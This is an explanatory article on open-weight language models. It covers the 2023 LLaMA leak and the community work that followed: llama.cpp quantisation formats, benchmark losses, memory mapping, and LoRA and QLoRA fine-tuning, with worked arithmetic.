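# Open-weight AI models: how public access changed their optimisation, and whether it helps people understand them

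## What open weights are, and how LLaMA's became public

An open-weight model is a neural network whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, along with its tokenizer and enough code and architectural detail to run it. The best-known examples are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and academic groups had posted language models online for years, but work on them by outsiders grew abruptly in March 2023, when an anonymous user leaked LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had intended only for approved researchers.

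Defenders of open release argue that it lets outsiders improve models and find out how they work. Meta made the second argument in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), writing that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand "how and why these large language models work", and so had held back efforts against bias, toxicity and misinformation. Opponents answer that nobody can recall a model file once it is public. Judging either side requires some idea of what the file contains.

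### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

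The weights are the numbers that determine this calculation. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular input. The smallest model described in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 activations for every token. Anyone who wants to trace how the model arrived at an answer has to look at the activations, which requires a copy of the weights or the cooperation of somebody who has one.

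The usual measure of how well a model predicts is perplexity. Take a test text of $N$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, note the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Since $N$ counts tokens, two models can be compared fairly only if they use the same tokenizer and test text. Perplexity is only a proxy for usefulness. Touvron and colleagues found that scores on most of the benchmarks they tracked rose as training perplexity fell, but on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, their two largest models scored about the same as each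 other throughout training.

### Why memory decides who can run a model

In training, a program feeds the model text, compares its probabilities with the token that really came next, and nudges the weights so as to make that token likelier. For the largest LLaMA, Meta's team did this over 1.4 trillion tokens on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 graphics processors (GPUs), which takes about 21 days. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is a far smaller job. But the machine has to keep the weights in fast memory, because a model like LLaMA uses practically all of them for each new token. The memory they take up is a matter of multiplication:

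$$\text{memory} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}.$$

Laboratories commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which is two bytes. LLaMA 7B has about 6.7 billion weights, so they take up about 13.4 GB. Nvidia's RTX 3060, a popular gaming card of the time, has 12 GB of memory, which is too little to hold them all.

The table compares the four LLaMA models with two earlier models, OPT (also from Meta) and BLOOM (from the BigScience research collaboration), which are the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3. The training figures come from Touvron and colleagues, and the last column shows the results of the formula.

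| Model | Parameters | Training time (GPU-hours) | Memory for the weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 82,432 | 13.4 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 billion | 135,168 | 26 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 billion | 530,432 | 65 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 1,022,362 | 130.4 GB |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 809,472 | 350 GB |
| BLOOM | 175 billion | 1,082,880 | 350 GB |

A single A100 GPU running continuously would take more than nine years to train even the smallest LLaMA model. Someone who already has the weights needs only a machine that can hold them.

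The memory figures are minimums. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that inference needs around 20% more memory than the weights alone, and long inputs increase it further. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that Meta released later. Its weights take 810 GB at 16 bits, and an input of the maximum length adds about 123 GB. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, needs even more memory because the program must also store a pending correction for each weight and a running record of earlier corrections. Full fine-tuning of the same model takes 3.25 TB. They estimate that the GPUs needed just to run it at 16 bits cost at least $300,000, so a model can be free to download even though most people who download it can't afford to run it.

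### Levels of access

Between a chat window and a complete release lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Access | What an outsider receives | What the outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Finished text, sometimes after hidden filters | Observe behaviour by hand |
| API (an interface for programs) | Text in reply to automated requests | Test behaviour at scale, build products |
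| API with token probabilities | Text plus the probabilities of some candidate tokens | Measure how confident the model is in its wording |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the developer's machines | Change behaviour without seeing the weights |
| Downloadable weights | Every weight, the tokenizer and code to run the model | Read and alter activations and weights, run the model offline |
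| Weights with data, code and checkpoints | The materials of training as well as its result | Trace behaviour back to training, or repeat the training |

Developers can give outsiders increasing levels of access to a model, but the order is rough and a developer may skip a level, for instance by selling hosted fine-tuning while withholding token probabilities. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through a hosted interface that returns mainly text. A model with downloadable weights is open-weight even if its training data stay secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

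The biggest change in the table comes when users can download the model, because this moves control from the developer to the user. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, the operator of an API can monitor requests, limit their rate, block a user at any time and change the underlying model without notice. A downloaded copy does not change, so researchers can use it to repeat an experiment. The developer also cannot monitor how the copy is used, which makes it useful for fraud.

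### Open-weight and open-source

Companies often call downloadable models "open source", a term with an older and stricter meaning in software. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, issued a separate definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Besides the weights, the developer must supply the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system".

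A developer who cannot legally share a dataset can meet that last requirement with a full description of the data's origin, selection and processing, so a system can meet the definition without being fully open in the sense above. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* traces the list of required components to votes in working groups that had each examined an existing AI system. The definition's critics include Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, who complained in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* of a "one size fits all" approach to what is really a spectrum.

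Meta's models partly support his view. The first LLaMA paper lists its data sources and their shares, including 67% from the web archive CommonCrawl and 4.5% from Wikipedia, but the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta allowed commercial use of the successor, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Neither model qualifies as open source. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Llama among the commercial systems that do not comply, along with Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and IBM's Granite, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for all of them.

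### LLaMA, from February to July 2023

Downloadable language models existed well before LLaMA. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. The Decoder recalled that worry when LLaMA leaked almost exactly four years later. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-J in 2021, and OPT and BLOOM arrived in 2022. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows the field closely, wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that none of the dozens of open models had quite suited him. He wanted one that was easy to run on his own hardware, about as capable as GPT-3, and open enough to tinker with. BLOOM was open enough, but its 350 GB of weights would not fit on a home computer, and the smaller models were much weaker than GPT-3.

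LLaMA closed that gap by training smaller models for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a bigger model and more data. They recommended, for example, about 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues objected that this advice ignores the compute needed to run the model, which recurs with every use. A smaller model trained for longer may take more compute to reach a given level of performance, but it takes less each time it is used. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving.

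The effect shows on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects where guessing scores about 25%. LLaMA 13B scored 46.9%, against 43.9% for GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size. Among the earlier downloadable models, EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored 33.6%, and the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 26.1%, barely above chance. Meta compiled these comparisons itself, and they also show the largest LLaMA, at 63.4%, behind the best closed models from Google and DeepMind. The 13B result mattered more to outsiders because the model could match GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests and run on a single data-centre GPU.

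Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It said it was "publicly releasing" the models, but people had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case among applicants from academia, industrial laboratories, government and civil society. The weights leaked about a week later. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user of the forum 4chan posted a torrent, a file-sharing link, to the 7B and 65B models on the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's own code page, on the pretext that it would save the company bandwidth.

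Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", stood by its strategy, and sent takedown requests for the copies on copyright grounds. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the episode the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. The takedowns came too late to matter, and the remaining obstacle to running the models was hardware. According to Analytics India Magazine, the first people to try the smallest model found that it needed close to 30 GB of GPU memory. This is twice the figure in the table above, probably because their software was loading each weight at 32 bits.

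On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop by storing the weights in fewer bits. Willison had the 7B model working on his machine that night and the 13B model the next morning. Within days other people had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds per token. Both were too slow for practical use, but in under two weeks the memory requirement had fallen far enough for the model to run on such small devices.

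The cost of adapting a model also fell. LLaMA as Meta trained it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. On 13 March a group at Stanford University published Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions with responses. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that it behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in a limited, preliminary evaluation, and that reproducing it cost less than $600. A student could afford that, but not the 82,432 GPU-hours it took to train LLaMA 7B. The group soon took its public demonstration offline, citing hosting costs among other reasons.

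By 18 March, *Week 3 of LLaMA* (zeke, 2023), a post for the model-hosting company Replicate, listed fifteen items built on or around the models, including a version in another programming language and a desktop application. Several are blog posts or Replicate's own tutorials, and the company stood to benefit from the excitement. It is hard to say how much of the activity depended on the leak. Stanford's researchers belonged to a group that Meta had invited to apply, so Alpaca might have appeared without it. The hobbyists' work is better evidence that the leak mattered, since most of them had no institution to apply from. Timing also helped, because ChatGPT had come out three months earlier and many people wanted something like it that they could take apart.

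On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta, calling the spread of the weights regrettable but predictable and asking what risk assessment the company had done before the release (US Senate, 2023). They acknowledged that full access allows research and testing that closed systems make harder. But they objected that a company can update or restrict a centralised model when people abuse it, and can't do that once the weights are on BitTorrent.

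In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a version tuned for conversation. It held back a 34-billion-parameter model because, according to Touvron and colleagues in the Llama 2 paper, they had not had time to test it sufficiently for harmful behaviour. They also note that other companies would not have to repeat the training, which took 3.3 million GPU-hours for the whole family. Users still had to supply the hardware to run the models. At 16 bits, the 70B model's weights take up about 140 GB, more than a single GPU of the kind Meta trained it on can hold.

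## Quantisation: storing the weights in fewer bits

Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB when each weight is stored in 16 bits. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model takes up about 39 GB, which fits on one data-centre GPU or a well-equipped laptop. In *81 posts tagged “llama”*, Willison reports running the model in a web browser in August 2023, on a Mac with 64 GB of memory, at 3.25 tokens per second.

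Only someone with a copy of the weights can quantise a model, so users of a closed model have to accept the precision its developer chose. Anyone who has downloaded a model can convert it with little computation. An 8-billion-parameter model takes under a minute on a large server.

### Rounding a block of weights

The simplest 4-bit format in Gerganov's llama.cpp goes by the name Q4_0. The converter cuts each row of a weight matrix into blocks of 32 neighbouring weights. In each block it finds the weight with the largest magnitude, $w_{\max}$, and divides it by −8 to get the block's scale $s$. It then divides every weight $w_i$ by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number, the code $q_i$. Four bits can tell sixteen values apart, so the codes run from −8 to 7. To run the model, the program multiplies each code by the scale again, which gives an approximate weight $\hat{w}_i$:

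$$s = \frac{w_{\max}}{-8}, \qquad q_i = \text{round}\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = s\,q_i.$$

A toy block of four weights shows the steps. The largest weight is 0.80, so the scale is −0.1.

| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.48 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Divided by the scale | −1.2 | 4.8 | −3.1 | −8.0 |
| Stored code | −1 | 5 | −3 | −8 |
| Weight when running | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

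The minus sign in the scale lets llama.cpp use all sixteen codes. Sixteen codes cannot lie evenly around zero, and llama.cpp at first divided the largest magnitude by 7 and left the code −8 unused. *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization* changed the rule so that the weight with the largest magnitude always gets the code −8, whatever its sign. In the toy block this cuts the gap between neighbouring values from 0.114 to 0.1 without using more storage, and existing software could still read the files. However, a large weight of the opposite sign loses accuracy. In the same block, −0.80 would need the code 8, which does not exist, so it would get 7 and be decoded as −0.7.

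Each block holds 32 codes of 4 bits and one 16-bit scale, so the cost per weight is

$$\frac{32 \times 4 + 16}{32} = 4.5 \text{ bits}.$$

For the 6.7 billion weights of LLaMA 7B, this comes to about 3.8 GB, down from 13.4 GB. The earliest 4-bit files were slightly bigger, at 5 bits per weight or 4.2 GB, because llama.cpp then used 32 bits for each scale. This is consistent with the "just 4GB" that Willison (2023) reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* the day after llama.cpp appeared. Both versions fit easily on the 12 GB gaming card that could not hold the original.

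The codes are used only for storage. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide for users of Alibaba's Qwen models, explains that the program converts them back into ordinary numbers before computing with them. The activations mostly keep their full precision.

### How large the rounding error is

Suppose a format uses $b$ bits to cover the range from $-a$ to $a$, where $a$ is the largest magnitude in the block. The step between neighbouring values is then about $2a/(2^b-1)$. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, and if the errors spread evenly over that interval, their variance is

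$$\frac{(\text{step})^2}{12}.$$

One more bit doubles the number of values and so roughly halves the step. The variance depends on the square of the step, so it falls to about a quarter. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives this derivation as a first approximation. The approximation is less accurate when a block contains a few very large weights or when some weights fall outside the range, as −0.80 did above.

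The same formula shows why the weights are split into blocks. If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single outlier would set $a$ for millions of weights. If the 0.80 in the toy block were 8.0, the scale would be −1 and the other three weights would all round to zero. With blocks of 32, an outlier can affect only the other 31 weights in its block.

Smaller blocks would confine the damage to fewer weights, but every block needs its own scale. With 8 weights to a block, the 16-bit scale adds 2 bits per weight instead of half a bit, which raises the total to 6 bits per weight. Much of the later work on formats has aimed to get the accuracy of small blocks without using so many bits for scales.

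### Better use of the same bits

One answer is to quantise the scales as well. ikawrakow (2023) proposed this to the llama.cpp project on 29 April in *QX_4 quantization*. His scheme groups 16 blocks of 8 weights into a "super-block" with one 16-bit scale, and stores each block's own scale in fewer bits relative to it. He expected the most benefit at 2 and 3 bits, but reported that the scheme also beat the existing 4-bit formats. The idea grew into llama.cpp's K-quants, a family of formats for 2 to 6 bits.

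The finished 4-bit version, Q4_K, has super-blocks of 256 weights in eight groups of 32. Each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, an offset that lets the sixteen values run from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. In the toy block, this divides the distance from −0.48 to 0.80 into 15 steps of about 0.085. Under the layout in *block_Q4_K*, documentation from the AI software company Modular, each super-block has 1,024 bits of codes, 96 bits of group scales and minimums, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block. The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0. An older format, Q4_1, also stores a minimum for every 32 weights but needs 5 bits per weight because it keeps the minimum and the scale at 16 bits each.

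Most files that people download mix several formats, so their names are a poor guide to size. The suffixes in names such as Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M stand for small and medium, and the larger variants keep more of the sensitive matrices at higher precision. *quantize*, the manual for llama.cpp's conversion tool, reports measurements on Llama 3.1 8B of 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 2.00 for IQ1_S, nominally a 1-bit format.

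*Kimi K3 GGUF*, a user's conversion of a 2.78-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, explains the reasoning behind one such mix of bit widths. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many parallel subnetworks, called experts. The experts hold nearly all the parameters. The user kept the layers that every token uses at 4.5 bits per weight. The final matrix, which produces the scores for the next token, got 8.5 bits because no later layer can average out its errors. The extra bits for this matrix added 0.06% to the file size.

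At 2 bits and below, rounding each weight separately leaves at most four values to choose from. I-quants, a later llama.cpp family, encode weights in small groups. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the converter matches each group, usually of 8 weights, to the most similar entry in a fixed list of reference vectors, called a codebook, and stores that entry's number. A codebook with 256 entries needs an 8-bit number, which for a group of 8 is one bit per weight before scales and any other extras. The codebook saves space by leaving out combinations of values that rarely occur.

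GPTQ and AWQ, two methods from universities, change how the weights are rounded and can be combined with various storage formats. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos, Hoefler and Alistarh of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich published in 2022, tries to preserve a layer's output and not the individual weights. For a weight matrix $W$ and the inputs $X$ that the layer receives on some sample text, it looks for a rounded matrix $\hat{W}$ that makes

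$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

small. It rounds the weights a column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. Suppose two weights, 0.14 and 0.13, always receive equal inputs, and the step is 0.1. Together they should contribute 0.27 times the input. Rounding each to the nearest value gives 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.2 in total. GPTQ would round the first to 0.1, add the missing 0.04 to the second to make 0.17, and round that to 0.2. The total is now 0.3, which is closer. This works only if the inputs are correlated, because otherwise one weight cannot stand in for another.

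AWQ, published in 2023 by an MIT-led group, uses the fact that the error in a weight is multiplied by the corresponding activation. According to Qwen's documentation, the method uses activations on sample data to find the weights that matter most, then scales them so that rounding damages them less. The earlier example weight of 0.14 rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.04. If the converter doubles it to 0.28 before rounding, it becomes 0.3. Halving the matching activation at run time then makes the weight act like 0.15, which reduces the error to 0.01. In general, doubling a weight halves its worst-case error, provided that it does not become the largest in its block and increase the block's scale.

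K-quants and I-quants originated in the volunteer project. Iwan Kawrakow, whose full name appears in the credits of Kawrakow's *ggml : make i-quants work with super-blocks of 64 (CPU,Metal)*, made the first proposal. Ideas have moved in both directions between the project and academic research. I-quants borrow from QuIP#, a method from Cornell University, and Levine and colleagues note that llama.cpp's conversion tools have adopted techniques from GPTQ and AWQ. For example, the tools can run sample text through the model to build an "importance matrix", which they use to choose scales that favour the most influential weights. K-quants resemble the compressed scales in QLoRA, a university method for fine-tuning quantised models that appeared about a month after Kawrakow's proposal.

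GPTQ also predates LLaMA, so research into 4-bit models had begun before the leak. The leak gave many people a model worth shrinking, and llama.cpp gave them a common place to try out formats. They left little explanation of why they designed the formats as they did.

### How much quality a model loses

Until recently, advice on which format to use was based mostly on anecdote and perplexity scores. Kurt converted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model into 13 llama.cpp formats and tested each on five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), HellaSwag (common-sense completions), IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (avoiding popular falsehoods). He also measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table shows some of the results.

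| Format | Reduction in file size | Benchmark average | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 46.9% | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 65.2% | 69.92 | 79.08 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.4% | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 70.8% | 69.17 | 77.33 | 7.62 |
| Q4_0 | 71.0% | 67.98 | 75.66 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M | 75.0% | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 77.2% | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 |

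The losses are small down to about 4 bits. Q4_K_M makes the file more than two-thirds smaller and lowers the average score by 0.32 points. Q4_K_S is almost exactly the same size as Q4_0 but has a better average score and better perplexity, the kind of gain K-quants were meant to bring. The losses grow quickly and unevenly below 4 bits. At Q3_K_S, the maths score falls by 9.3 points, while HellaSwag falls only from 72.51 to 71.87. One plausible reason is that a maths problem takes several steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the answer.

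Q5_0 scores 1.45 points higher than the original on GSM8K, but the standard error is a little over one point for each version, so the difference could easily be chance rather than an improvement from rounding. Kurt also advises caution about it. The fall at Q3_K_S is far too large to be chance.

The benchmark averages seem to miss some changes. The GSM8K scores above come from lenient marking, which accepts the right number in almost any form. Under stricter marking, which requires the expected answer format, the original model scores 24.64, Q4_K_M scores 14.48 and Q5_0 scores 37.68. Quantisation therefore seems to have changed how the model sets out its answers, even where it got the same number of problems right. Perplexity would not have revealed this either. Q5_0 and Q5_K_S both have a perplexity of 7.43, but their lenient GSM8K scores are 79.08 and 75.66.

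These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model on fairly short tasks, so the safest 4-bit format may be different for a much larger model or for one that reasons over thousands of tokens.

### Speed

Quantised models should also generate text faster. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained why in an August 2023 comment that Willison reposted. When a computer generates one stream of text, it has to fetch all the weights from memory for every token, and its processor spends most of the time waiting for them. An Apple M2 laptop can move about 100 GB per second, which limits LLaMA 7B to about 7 tokens per second at 16 bits (13.4 GB) and about 26 when quantised to 3.8 GB.

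Speed measurements only partly agree. The next table shows the speeds Kurt measured on a server without a GPU and those in llama.cpp's manual, which does not list the hardware used. Both sets are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Format | File size (GiB) | Tokens per second, Kurt | Tokens per second, llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.96 | 2.83 | 29.17 |
| Q8_0 | 7.95 | 5.03 | 50.93 |
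| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.33 | 58.67 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.33 | 6.85 | 67.23 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 5.12 | 71.93 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.36 | 4.65 | 76.71 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.41 | 9.91 | 69.84 |

In the llama.cpp column, speed rises as files shrink until about 4 bits, after which the extra work of unpacking the codes probably cancels the gain. In Kurt's column, Q6_K is faster than both 4-bit K-quants although its file is more than a third larger, so memory traffic cannot be the only limit. His machine had two processors with 96 cores in total, and the results may reflect how well each format's code ran there more than the formats in general, so they should not guide the choice of format for a laptop.

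Quantisation helps less with reading a prompt. The program processes many prompt tokens at once, so it uses each weight it fetches for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The 16-bit model read prompts fastest in llama.cpp's figures, and in Kurt's it was faster than ten of the 13 quantised versions.

### Model files and the 6 GB mistake

llama.cpp packs a model into a single file that contains the weights together with the settings needed to use them. The first version of the format was called GGML, after Gerganov's underlying software library, and its successor, GGUF, fixed some design flaws. By May 2026, Levine and colleagues could count 177,691 GGUF models on the hosting site Hugging Face that were compatible with their software. The convenience brought a risk of its own. In early 2024 the security researcher Neil Archibald reported that the library did not check incoming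 files carefully enough, so a malicious model file could corrupt a computer's memory. The maintainers patched the flaws within a week of hearing about them.

In April 2023 the format changed for a different reason: to support memory mapping, which makes a file on disk appear as part of a program's memory and fetches each piece when the program first uses it. Previously, llama.cpp had copied the model file into its own memory. Operating systems also keep recently read files in a cache, so the weights could end up in memory twice. Justine Tunney (2023), a programmer who volunteered on the project, announced that with this change llama.cpp could load LLaMA "100x faster using half as much memory".

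Several volunteers contributed to the faster loading. A first attempt kept the old file layout and improved loading by only 18%, because it still copied the data. Tunney then wrote a prototype to prove that near-instant loading was possible. An anonymous contributor called Slaren, whom she describes as coming from 4chan, noticed that the 7B model could be mapped into memory without changing its file, and wrote the first version that the project adopted. Meta had released the larger models in several pieces, so Tunney changed the conversion tool to join them, and LLaMA 65B went from eight files to one of 38 GB. Another volunteer made the memory mapping work on Windows.

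Many users then concluded that a 30-billion-parameter model could run in less than 6 GB of memory. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning teacher, corrected them in a thread on 3 April (Howard, 2023). At 4 bits each, the 30 billion weights alone take up 15 GB, and LLaMA needs practically all of them for every token. The mistake arose because operating systems tend to list mapped files as cache rather than as the program's own memory, so the program appeared to use far less memory than it did. *mmap is (mostly) not magic* (2023), a developer's note on the thread, adds that several programs running the same model can share one mapped copy.

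Tunney's claim that memory mapping halves memory use is correct if it refers only to removing the second copy of the weights. The first copy is no smaller, and she says in her post that LLaMA needs every part of the file as soon as it starts running. The hundredfold speed-up applies mainly to restarts, when the file is already in the cache, because the first load still has to come from disk. Howard also pointed out that anyone with a separate GPU still has to copy the weights to it.

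Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights unused for any one token, so in principle they can run with the inactive experts on disk. However, each new token can use different experts, and reading them from disk is slow. In *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine*, a forum user claims to have run a 754-billion-parameter model this way on a home computer, with peak memory use of 8.34 GB. Nobody appears to have verified the figure, and it could repeat the accounting error of 2023 if it leaves out the cache.

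### Models released at 4 bits

The first LLaMA's developers trained and released it at 16 bits, and outsiders shrank it afterwards. This is still common. In *28 posts tagged “llama-cpp”*, Willison describes trying a 16.8 GB version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in 2026. The company Unsloth had made this Q4_K_M file from the 55.6 GB original. But some developers now quantise their models themselves.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. MXFP4 also stores weights in blocks of 32, but the codes stand for small floating-point numbers, which lie closer together near zero. Each block's scale takes up 8 bits instead of 16, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. Some recent chips can calculate with MXFP4 directly, and on other hardware software can unpack the numbers. llama.cpp's *LLM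 inference in C/C++* lists its support for MXFP4 as a collaboration with Nvidia.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit integer weights. According to *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, a volunteer's conversion, Moonshot used quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. The volunteer patched llama.cpp's Q4_0 to imitate Moonshot's rounding for the experts, and kept everything else at 8 bits. At 4.55 bits per weight, the file is still 543.6 GiB, far more than a home computer's memory can hold.

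Training with the rounding in place should lose less quality than rounding afterwards. Outsiders have a harder time confirming this for a particular model if the developer publishes only the 4-bit weights, because they have no 16-bit original to test them against.

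## Low-rank fine-tuning and model merging

Quantisation lets people run a model on modest hardware. Changing how the model behaves usually requires further training, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as running it. Users of open weights have two ways to avoid needing that much memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Merging uses arithmetic on the weights to combine models that other people have fine-tuned, and needs no training.

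### Where the memory goes

For each weight, fine-tuning stores a pending correction called the gradient, which shows how the error would change if the weight moved slightly. It also stores a record of earlier corrections. The Adam algorithm usually keeps this record as two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises that total.

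| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit master copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, at 32 bits each | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

The master copy is needed because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. At 16 bytes per parameter, training LLaMA 7B takes about 107 GB of memory, eight times the 13.4 GB its weights take up when the model runs. Activations need additional memory.

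Other set-ups need less memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of more than 780 GB for LLaMA 65B, or about 12 bytes per parameter. The earlier figure of 3.25 TB for Llama 3.1 405B works out to about 8 bytes per parameter. Even at 8 bytes, LLaMA 7B would not fit on any gaming card of 2023.

### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided most of this cost by freezing the model's weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, they train two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and use

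$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the change. The number $r$ is the rank. With a rank of 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&2\\6&-2&4\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Six numbers determine all nine entries of a 3-by-3 matrix of rank 1, but every row must be a multiple of the same row. A larger matrix of rank 8 can be written as a sum of eight rank-1 matrices.

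The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as $r(d+k)$, and for a rank of 8 this is

$$8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536,$$

or 0.39% of the original. Only these parameters need gradients and running averages. The program starts $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

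Such a restricted change can be enough because fine-tuning seems to need few independent directions. Earlier research had found that pre-trained language models could learn new tasks even when training could change their weights only within a small random subspace. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft guessed that the change in each matrix would also have a low rank, and found that a rank of one or two was enough on some tasks, even for GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide.

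Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-3 took 1.2 TB of GPU memory. LoRA took 350 GB, the same amount that the model's weights occupy at 16 bits. The trained addition, called an adapter, was 35 MB, so a hundred customised versions of the model would need about 354 GB of storage instead of 35 TB. After training, the user can add $BA$ to the frozen weights, so the model runs no slower than before, and can subtract it to recover the original. Older adapters added layers to the network, which slowed GPT-2 by 20 to 30% when it handled one short request at a time.

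### QLoRA: fine-tuning on top of 4-bit weights

LoRA still has to keep the frozen weights in memory, and at 16 bits per weight LLaMA 65B takes up 130 GB. Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington stored the frozen weights in 4 bits and trained 16-bit adapters on top. As in llama.cpp, the program converts the 4-bit codes back into ordinary numbers before computing with them. During training, it passes gradients through the frozen weights to the adapters and leaves the stored codes unchanged.

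The number format is 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. It spaces its sixteen values so that each represents about the same number of weights. Trained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, so the values are closer together near zero, and one of them is exactly zero. Evenly spaced values would use too many of the sixteen on large weights, which are rare.

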